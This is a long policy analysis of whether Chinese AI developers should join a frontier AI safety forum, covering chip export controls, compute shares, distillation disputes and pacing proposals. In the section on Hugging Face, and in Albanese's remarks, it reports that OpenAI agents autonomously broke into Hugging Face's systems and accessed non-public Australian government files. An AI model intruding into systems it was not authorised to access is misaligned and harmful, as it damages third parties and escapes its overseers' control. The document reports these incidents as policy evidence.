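Few H200s reached China at first. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). More Chinese buyers had licences by then, but *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) also described deliveries as negligible. Kessler doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, since *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a report that he had pressed staff to approve sales, sometimes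 over other agencies' objections.

Beijing was also holding the chips back. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. Each company's allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, and most of them had to stay outside the mainland. In November, sources told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for import approval and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 (CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*).

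Kessler's testimony is therefore out of date, but the size of the stockpile is uncertain. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter to 25 October, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. If that covered all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, far too little for an H200. Either Nvidia recorded most of the sales in another period or had not yet recorded them, or the sources' estimate is too high. Nvidia said on 17 November it had stopped shipping these products to China, but did not explain why.

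### The rules in December 2026

The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim rule, and the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so details may change. The controls now restrict Chinese developers in four main ways:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to China. The bureau presumes that it will refuse the strongest ones, but considers the H200 and similar chips case by case. Exporters must show, among other things, that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what they ship to American users, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips.
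- Suppliers need a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips.
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have joined the countries for which exporters need a licence, because the bureau sees a high risk that chips sent there will go on to China. Companies with American headquarters can qualify for an exception. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.
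- Contract chipmakers must presume that many advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless the designer has approved or authorised status. This makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own designs made abroad.

The data-centre rule is the largest change. The bureau had previously advised that the export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity as a service, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they couldn't import.

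Data centres that already provide this much capacity have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) warns that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes. The bureau will review applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those on shopping sites.

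The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the repeal also removed the licence category for AI model weights.

### China's share of computing capacity

Researchers usually convert different chips into "H100-equivalents". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this means dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent because its main advantage over the H100 is in memory.

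*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, 2025), a common baseline, reports that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset in March 2025 and China about 15%. The dataset covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world total. *Compute Power by Geography* by Visuals for Humans, which uses Epoch AI's data on 482 clusters, gives 77.6% for the United States and 10.8% for China.

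Other estimates also suggest that China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, which implies a world total of around 20 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, which implies a Chinese total of around 2 million. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

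China must keep adding chips quickly just to maintain its share. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the chips Google designs, which is about as much computing power as all of China had at the end of 2025.

China's own production has not filled the gap. Huawei reportedly aimed to make 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Even if Huawei had met that target and every chip had equalled an H100, its output that year would have been about 2% of the world total. Epoch AI also says that many of the chips had defects and that supply was split among many developers, which makes one large training run harder. Huawei has tried to make up for weaker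 chips by linking many of them together, as in the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which AP saw on display in Shanghai in July 2026.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Some of the compute that the controls were meant to block reached China anyway. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Its median estimate of their share of China's training capacity was 10%. Epoch AI later estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

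Trade records give some independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the mismatch, but the records do not show which developers received the servers.

Estimates of how much compute Chinese companies rent are even less precise. The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Adding the lower bound to the 2 million inside China would raise Chinese companies' share of world compute from about 10% to 13%. Adding the upper bound, which is the most they could be renting, would raise it to 55%.

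A study reported in The Indian Express's *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* claims that leading Chinese open-weight models contain numerical patterns that suggest training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. Such patterns could reveal the type of chip but not its location. A Blackwell smuggled into China could leave the same pattern as one rented in Malaysia, even though smuggling and overseas rental are different gaps in the controls.

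### From chips to training runs and paid services

A rough calculation shows how many chips a training run needs. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training. If it achieves 40% of that speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, it completes:

0.4 × 10^15 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

At that rate, a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's needs about 1,100 chips. Reaching the EU's 10^25 threshold takes about 3,200 chips, and reaching California's 10^26 threshold takes about 32,000. Based on Epoch's speculative estimate of its compute, Grok 4 would have needed about 160,000.

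The 10,000 H200s that several Chinese companies reportedly received would therefore be enough for a run three times the European threshold. Even the 750 chips that a data centre can offer without a licence under the new rule could repeat DeepSeek-V3's run in a little over four months. The controls make very large runs difficult, but a major Chinese company could still exceed the European threshold.

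A developer can't use all its chips for one final training run, because it also needs them for experiments and for serving customers. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving its products. A Chinese company with far fewer chips has to make the same trade-off, so a popular model can leave less capacity for training the next one.

Chinese companies say the controls hurt them. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that chip restrictions, rather than money, were the company's problem. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November 2026 rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express. These companies would benefit from looser rules, so their statements are weaker evidence than the prices buyers pay. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on China's unofficial market, about three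 times the price a year earlier.

A chip shortage could also affect whether developers publish weights. A company that can't serve millions of users can still gain influence by letting others run its model on their own chips. Alibaba's decision to keep its largest Qwen 4 model closed fits this, because Alibaba can sell access through its large cloud business. But developers also publish weights to win users abroad and build a reputation, and no study cited here separates the effect of those motives from the effect of the shortage.

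If running models for customers becomes easier, more Chinese developers may choose to offer paid services. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules.

### Whether other gains offset the controls

Although no Chinese model has set a record for overall capability, the controls have not stopped Chinese developers from releasing strong models, partly because developers can now reach a given level of ability with far fewer chips, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5. American companies can also use more efficient methods, especially when Chinese developers publish them, so efficiency gains help China reach a fixed level of ability more than they help it overtake the leader. A forum concerned with a particular danger, such as a model that can carry out serious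 cyberattacks, should expect the controls to delay Chinese models with that ability but not to prevent them permanently.

Distillation, which American companies accuse Chinese developers of using, would have a similar effect. It can help a developer catch up cheaply, but another company has to train the stronger model first. Domestic chips could have a larger effect because they add computing capacity, although Huawei's reported production target for 2025 was small compared with world supply.

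It is harder to say how many frontier releases the controls have prevented. OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first rule, so the release counts cover only the period after the controls began, and there is no earlier period of similar competition to compare it with. American companies were also spending much more on computing than Chinese ones, and might have stayed ahead without any controls.

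Beijing's own restrictions make the effect of American controls even harder to isolate. If a Chinese developer lacks H200s in November 2026, the cause could be American licensing, Chinese import policy or Nvidia's decision to stop shipping. Chinese developers' efficiency may also result partly from the controls, since a shortage gives engineers more reason to save compute. The controls have probably made very large Chinese training runs rarer, but the evidence does not support a specific estimate of how many releases they have prevented.

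### A scenario for the omitted share

A forum can still test how much its decision depends on chip policy. The example below assumes that:

- 20 releases a year pass the forum's cut-off, and four come from China. This is the same one-fifth share as in LiveBench's top 15 in October 2026.
- China begins with 10% of world computing capacity.
- The number of releases from other countries stays at 16.
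- Chinese releases respond to China's compute share in one of three ways: not at all, because other gains fully offset the change; by the square root of the change; or in direct proportion to it.

The table shows the share of releases that a forum without Chinese members would miss.

| China's compute share | Full offset | Partial offset (square root) | No offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 15% | 11% |
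| 10% (starting point) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 26% | 33% |

For example, if China's share doubles and nothing offsets the change, its releases rise from four to eight. The total rises to 24 releases, and the forum misses a third of them.

China's share of world computing capacity could halve in a year even if its own capacity grew. If world capacity grew from 20 million to 50 million H100-equivalents while China's grew from 2 million to 2.5 million, China's share would fall from 10% to 5%. Admitting all 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong would add only about one percentage point. To reach 20%, China would need 10 million H100-equivalents, which would require much greater domestic production, imports or overseas rental.

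Chip policy affects the omitted share less than the definition of the frontier does. Halving or doubling China's compute share moves the omitted share between 11% and 33%, while changing the definition moves it between zero and 100%.

### What the controls mean for a forum

Chip policy may change the membership of a forum that selects members by training compute. A Chinese developer's training compute could be below 10^25 FLOP one year and above it the next because Beijing approved a chip shipment or a foreign data centre obtained a licence.

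The controls can also make excluding Chinese developers seem less harmful than it is. If they slow Chinese developers, they extend the lead that members of an American-only forum already have. But policy on the H200 chip went from near-prohibition to licensed sales and then to a halt in shipments in under a year, so a membership rule meant to last several years should not depend on the present gap continuing.

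The controls have caused resentment in Beijing but have not ended cooperation between the governments. At the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping objected to "overstretching" national security in AI, AP reported. After the November rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Yet Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect, and the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of closer cooperation on AI. They also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

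That is evidence about governments, and developers may decide differently. A company that wants American chips has a reason to show Washington that it is responsible. It also needs Beijing's permission to import them, so it is unlikely to join a forum that Beijing opposes.

### Trading chip access for participation

The US government could use the controls as a bargaining tool by granting licences to Chinese developers that join a safety forum, accept its tests and report serious incidents. This trade could work because Chinese companies badly want computing power and a licence can carry conditions. The January 2026 rule already requires customers to screen remote users, and it requires exporters to identify certain remote users in advance. The conditions in the bureau's summary do not include safety tests for the models that customers train on the chips, but a future rule could add them.

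The main objection is that more computing power could increase the danger the forum is meant to reduce. IFP opposed sales of the B30A, a proposed Blackwell chip more than 12 times as powerful as the H20, partly because they would let Chinese developers build supercomputers as powerful as American ones at a similar cost. The United States also could not take chips back if a developer left the forum after receiving them.

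The offer may also be worth less than it seems. The Chinese government was reportedly holding back H200s that the US government had already approved, so more licences would not necessarily get developers more chips. American policy also changes quickly, and a Chinese company might share sensitive test results and then lose its licence a few months later. The Chinese government could reasonably object that the trade gave the US government control over which Chinese companies could join an international forum.

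Companies that joined mainly for chips would have little reason to do more than the minimum needed to keep their licences. The forum would need a way to judge whether they were contributing useful information, and the US government would have to be willing to withdraw their access to chips if they were not.

Rented computing would avoid some of these problems, because a data centre can cut off a customer that breaks the terms. A forum could start by offering a small amount, reserved for safety tests. The new data-centre rule would not require a licence for fewer than about 750 chips, though other restrictions could still apply to a particular company. This small amount would be a much weaker incentive than access to thousands of chips for training, but it would also add much less to a developer's ability to build a more dangerous model.

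## Reasons for and against giving Chinese developers a seat

Most arguments for admitting Chinese developers start from the point that a forum has little influence over companies outside it, while most arguments against concern what would happen inside the forum once they joined. Both sides draw on the events of 2026, especially a dispute over distillation, in which American companies accuse Chinese companies of training on American models' outputs without permission.

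### Arguments for inclusion

Supporters usually argue first that a model can do harm far from its developer's home country. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that no leader, company or nation could manage AI alone, The Business Times reported. On the same day, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files. Neither Australia nor China had a seat in any forum of American companies, and China has just as much reason as Australia to want early warning about American models.

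The best reply is that another forum could deal with a shared danger. Washington and Beijing can warn each other about incidents through a government channel without DeepSeek joining an industry group. But a government can only pass on what it knows, and the developer usually learns of an incident first.

Companies worldwide use Chinese open-weight models, which gives them a more direct interest in including the developers. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* names Pinterest and Airbnb among the Western companies that have experimented with Chinese-built models. *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that a BMW representative at the Shanghai conference in July 2026 said the company had adopted Qwen and DeepSeek. A dangerous flaw in one of these models would affect companies in many countries. Opponents can point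 out that anyone may download the weights and test them without the developer's help, but that testing starts only after release, and outsiders do not know what data the developer used or which safeguards it tried and dropped.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that until recently, governments learned about new frontier models only after a public announcement, or when a company chose to tell them earlier. A forum without Chinese members still learns about Chinese models this way. However, a seat alone would not solve the problem, because a developer has commercial reasons to hide an unreleased model from its competitors. The need for earlier information is therefore a reason to admit Chinese developers only if every member, American or Chinese, has to report some test results before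 release.

Some supporters also expect China to reject rules it did not help write. Ben Garfinkel and Lennart Heim of GovAI reported this view in 2023, after a workshop on the upcoming Bletchley summit. In *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, they wrote that China is more likely to adopt a framework if it can see itself as a co-creator. Three staff members of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, argued in The Diplomat's *To Prevent an AI Apocalypse, the World Needs to Work With China* that the country's rules on generative AI and its technical safety research were signs that it had the will and expertise to cooperate.

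Chinese commentators make a similar argument about companies. Liu Gang, an economist at a Chinese AI research institute, told Global Times in September 2026 that meaningful governance needs all the major technology players, including Chinese ones. The main counterexample is the EU's AI Act, which applies to Chinese developers that place models on the European market, although China did not help write it. A company may follow rules it did not help write if it wants access to customers. A voluntary forum cannot shut companies out of a market, so it depends more on goodwill.

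### The Chinese model that Hugging Face used

Supporters of cooperation often cite a case from July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the company's systems. Staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions using frontier models through paid services. This meant submitting real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

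The company then ran Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Hugging Face said the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. A few days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack.

Sherman (2026) argued in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that if the United States had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the American ones that did not work. He accepted that a Chinese model could contain a deliberately planted flaw, but he wanted policymakers to consider particular uses of a model instead of sorting models by country.

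The incident is good evidence against a blanket ban but much weaker evidence for a seat. Hugging Face did not need to contact Zhipu to use the model. It benefited from open weights and looser safeguards, which an attacker could also have used, and it said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. A forum that included both Zhipu and the American providers could still work on the problem the incident exposed, which is how to help defenders without helping attackers equally.

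### Arguments against inclusion

The most concrete objection is that knowledge may leak. A description of how someone broke one model's safeguards can help others break a similar model's, and a detailed test of a dangerous capability can show a competitor what to train for. None of the public allegations against Chinese developers in 2026 involves a leak from a safety forum, but few of these developers have had the chance to cause one. A forum can reduce the risk by sharing less, but this makes it less useful to everyone.

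A Chinese member might also be unable to keep secrets from its own government, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. American officials have also claimed that DeepSeek contributes to China's military and intelligence work. Collins (2026) reported in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* that the White House had held back from putting the company on the Entity List to avoid raising tensions. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled items without a licence. Because the reason for not listing DeepSeek was diplomatic, the decision doesn't show whether the claim is true.

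Like Chinese developers, American developers answer to a government, and some sell to its armed forces. Members of a forum that includes both could therefore assume that both governments will see whatever they circulate. They could still discuss how to report an incident or describe a test, but they would have to leave out working attack methods.

Garfinkel and Heim recorded another objection, that participants would explore some topics less freely with Chinese representatives in the room. They noted that side meetings for smaller groups would partly address this. However, Chinese members who know that the important conversation happens elsewhere have less reason to contribute.

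Membership can also make a company look more careful than it is. MiniMax signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in February 2025, and a year later Anthropic accused it of running the largest of three distillation campaigns. The commitments do not cover distillation, so the alleged conduct would not break them, but a customer who took the signature as a sign of general good behaviour would have read too much into it. Non-Chinese developers raise the same problem. OpenAI was a member of the Frontier Model Forum long before its agents broke into Hugging Face. A forum can limit unearned credit by publishing which requirements each member has met.

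The remaining worry is that a larger forum will agree to weaker standards. If every member must agree, the least willing member sets the standard, and a larger group is more likely to include an unwilling one. But that member would not necessarily be a Chinese developer. Zhipu was among the first companies to sign the Seoul commitments, while xAI, an American company, accepted only one chapter of the EU's code of practice. Members can also decide by majority vote or let a smaller group adopt stricter rules.

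### The distillation dispute

Developers routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026).

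Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) contained the most detailed allegations. Anthropic, which does not sell access to its Claude models in China, said three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Alleged exchanges | Abilities that Anthropic said it was after |
|---|---|---|
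| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers for use in training, and avoiding politically sensitive topics |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning as an agent, tool use, coding, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent and coordinating tools |

Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught the MiniMax campaign in progress, and said that MiniMax switched almost half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

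These details make the allegations plausible, but outsiders cannot check them without the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with all three companies and supports export controls. The number of exchanges does not measure how much a model improved. MiniMax accounted for nearly 80% of the alleged total and DeepSeek for less than 1%, so it would be misleading to treat the three companies as equally responsible.

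Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three American companies had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms. It described this as a rare collaboration between fierce competitors.

The dispute grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and other officials accused the company of stealing American technology. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Anthropic's Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quoted AI experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that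 a model's output has no copyright protection.

Two facts weaken Xian's timing argument. Anthropic had first launched Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before K3. Developers can also apply distillation in post-training, the later stage that refines particular skills, so they don't need to train a model from scratch. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that efforts to stop distillation mainly affect this stage. Still, the short interval makes it unlikely that most of K3's ability came from Fable 5.

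In September, the US cyber defence agency accused six Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu) of distilling American models. It said they had done so since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. At the end of the month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

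The companies have said little in reply:

- Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's improvements came from changes to the model's architecture, and denied that they came from distillation, VOA reported in December. It had declined to comment to the news agency AFP in September.
- DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's allegations by late February, according to Liu, who had also asked it about Anthropic's.
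- MiniMax received the same request from Liu, whose report contains no answer from the company.

The Chinese government has replied more fully. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) said the American claims reflected a double standard and lacked "any actual evidence". It also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but did not name any. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that in September the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique and promised countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

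Reuters has since found independent evidence that the practice is common in China. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found firms and universities using American models to produce training data. But the review covered far more than the three companies that Anthropic named, and distillation in general is legal. The Reuters report, which The Straits Times published as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, also described a July meeting in Chengdu where Chinese officials told their American counterparts that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete promises.

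The main consequence for membership is a conflict of interest, because part of the Frontier Model Forum's work is directed against Chinese developers. Moonshot, for example, could not sensibly join a discussion of how OpenAI detects Moonshot's accounts. To avoid this, the Forum could move that work into a separate group, or its members could leave the Forum as it is and meet Chinese developers elsewhere.

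Excluding Chinese developers from forums does not stop distillation, however. Anthropic said that the three companies reached Claude through commercial resellers, which anyone can pay, so they did not need a seat in a forum to gain access.

The allegations matter more as evidence of whether a company would keep an agreement. If Anthropic is right, these developers hid their identity to get around rules they knew about, which should worry a forum that relies on honest reports. No independent body has publicly examined the records. A forum could ask the accuser to show them to a neutral reviewer, and could let the applicant respond. It should do this separately for each company. Three of the eight Chinese developers introduced at the start, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi, are not among the six that the September advisory named.

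### The positions of Washington and Beijing

The US government objects to international control of AI. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that his country "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" the technology. The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand" and that international bodies should help countries build their own capacity. In the remarks quoted by The Business Times, neither man ruled out technical exchange.

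Xi Jinping objects to using security as a reason for exclusion. In a speech in Shanghai in July, he asked all sides to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He also said that AI must always remain under human control and that the world should recognise the UN's important role, Ma and Zhang reported. China's foreign ministry went further in September and called the UN the main channel for global AI governance, according to Global Times.

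Each position also serves its government's interests. American companies lead in general capability and have the most to lose from a global regulator. China is the main target of the chip controls, and it has more support in the UN than in groups that the United States organises. But the two positions leave some common ground. A voluntary group in which companies compare test methods would not be the global regulator that Trump rejects, and if it admitted Chinese developers on the same terms as others, it would avoid the exclusion that Xi criticises.

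### Which predictions about Bletchley held

The British government faced a similar choice in 2023, when it decided whether to invite China to the first AI Safety Summit. Some critics objected to the invitation because of recent spying allegations. Petropoulos wrote in *Without China onside, Sunak’s global AI safety summit will be pointless* that leaving China out would be like "disinviting the Soviets from the nuclear arms talks". Garfinkel and Heim recorded predictions from both sides, which readers can check against later events.

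There is little sign that China's presence made others less keen to take part in the summit, as opponents had feared it would. More than two dozen countries and the European Union took part, and the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, shared the opening stage with China's vice minister of science and technology. The fear that disagreement would make the summit unproductive also looks exaggerated, since the United States and China both signed the declaration, although its duties were not binding and signing therefore required little of them.

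The prediction about frankness was never properly tested. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies discussed frontier model testing, and the chair's statement on that session did not list China. The hosts had in effect adopted the side meetings that Garfinkel and Heim suggested, which let them include China and still hold the most sensitive discussion without it.

Supporters were wrong that Bletchley might be the only chance to include China, which took part in the later summits and now has a direct dialogue with Washington. They were right that other important groups would leave China out by default, as the network of testing institutes did in 2024. They also expected chip controls to delay China's most dangerous models but not prevent them, which fits the evidence so far.

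It is harder to judge the claim that China would reject rules it had not helped to write, because the British did invite China. Zhipu's signature at Seoul six months later is consistent with the claim, but China still founded its own organisation in 2026.

China's presence did not ruin the Bletchley summit, which gives some reason to doubt that it would ruin other meetings. But Bletchley was a two-day summit at which governments agreed on general language. A forum in which competing developers regularly discuss their models' weaknesses would require much more of its members.

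### A small strict forum or a large weaker one

Treaty researchers have long examined the choice between depth (how much an agreement requires) and breadth (how many take part). In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) modelled states that differ in how much cooperation they want. If all of them join at the start, the reluctant ones weaken the common rules. If the states that want the most cooperation start alone, they can set demanding rules and admit others later, as those states come to want something similar. Starting small can produce deeper cooperation, even when the group ends up large.

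For a safety forum, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument favours agreeing on strict terms first and inviting Chinese developers afterwards. Belfield similarly suggests that an international AI agency could grow out of cooperation among allies, with access to advanced chips as the reason for others to join. But Garfinkel and Heim reported that China may not accept a finished set of rules. Admitting members later works only if they want what membership offers.

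Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, reached a more favourable result for large groups. In *Consensus Treaties* (2002), each country benefits when others cut pollution, whether or not it has joined the treaty, so each is tempted to stay out and leave the cuts to others. The members can threaten to cut less if one of them leaves, but doing so would also hurt them, and the threat becomes less credible as the group grows. Asking less of each member reduces the temptation to leave, so a treaty that asks a little of many countries can sometimes achieve more than one that asks a lot of a few.

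A simple calculation shows what is at stake:

Risk removed = share of total risk covered × average cut among members

Suppose the members of a forum without Chinese developers account for 70% of the total risk from frontier models and cut that risk by half. This removes 0.70 × 0.50 = 35% of the total. If admitting Chinese developers raises the members' share to 95%, the larger forum has to cut its members' risk by 0.35 ÷ 0.95, or about 37%, to do equally well. A 40% cut would remove 38% of the total and make inclusion worthwhile, but a 30% cut would remove only 28.5%.

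These numbers are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on how much of the risk comes from China. In the table, the larger forum always covers 95%, and the smaller one always halves its members' risk.

| Chinese developers' share of total risk | Coverage without them | Risk the smaller forum removes | Cut the larger forum needs to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 45% | 47% |
| 10% | 85% | 42.5% | 45% |
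| 25% | 70% | 35% | 37% |
| 40% | 55% | 27.5% | 29% |
| 60% | 35% | 17.5% | 18% |

If Chinese developers account for only 5% of the risk, including them is worthwhile only if the rules remain almost as strict as before. If they account for 40%, the rules could be about two-fifths less strict and the larger forum would still reduce risk as much as the smaller one. Their share of releases is a poor measure of their share of risk, because one dangerous open-weight model may matter more than several harmless ones. A forum concerned with abilities that no model has yet shown would choose a low figure, since Chinese developers have not produced the most capable model overall. The figure would be much higher for a forum concerned with people removing safeguards from downloaded models.

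The formula also uses one average cut, although members may cut their risk by different amounts. If the original members still cut their risk by half and Chinese developers cut theirs by only 10%, the forum in the 25% example removes 37.5% of the total, more than it removed without them. Weak compliance by new members therefore doesn't by itself make inclusion a mistake. Inclusion can do harm if it leads the other members to do less, or if an existing member leaves. Losing a developer responsible for 20% of the risk would reduce the larger forum's coverage to 75%, and the average cut it needs would rise to about 47%.

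The formula ignores leaks, which would count against the larger forum. It also ignores effects on outsiders, which can make a forum more or less effective. A developer outside the forum may copy the safety methods that members publish, in which case the smaller forum achieves more than 35%. But if strict rules make members' models less useful, customers may switch to an outsider's model, which moves some of the risk outside the forum.

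Finally, multiplying the two numbers assumes that risk falls in proportion to the number of developers taking precautions. That is reasonable for accidents inside each company but much less so for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose the least protected model available. Strict safeguards at six American companies may achieve little against misuse if a seventh developer publishes an equally capable model without them, so coverage is worth more there than the table shows.

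## Whether limits on development can hold without Chinese developers

Including Chinese developers matters more for limiting development than for any other function of a forum. An agreement to slow down, or to stop at a set level of capability, is fragile if some developers stay outside it, because they can keep working and gain on the members. Sharing test methods depends much less on full membership, and can be useful even if half the world's developers stay away.

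Pacing means developing frontier models more slowly than developers could, so that safety work keeps up. Leaders and employees of American AI companies made at least five public proposals for pacing or capability limits in 2026, and the proposals differ widely in how they treat China.

### The proposals from June to November 2026

In June, Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts. The organisation would make joint action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. The article does not mention China. Whether "leading AI efforts" includes Moonshot or Alibaba depends on how one defines the frontier.

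More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter in July. They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Meta executives and OpenAI researchers. In the passage CBS quoted, the signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown, and did not name any country.

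In September, Amodei (2026) set out a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in that order. Under this plan, companies would coordinate only within democratic countries and China would take part through its government, so DeepSeek and Moonshot would not take part directly.

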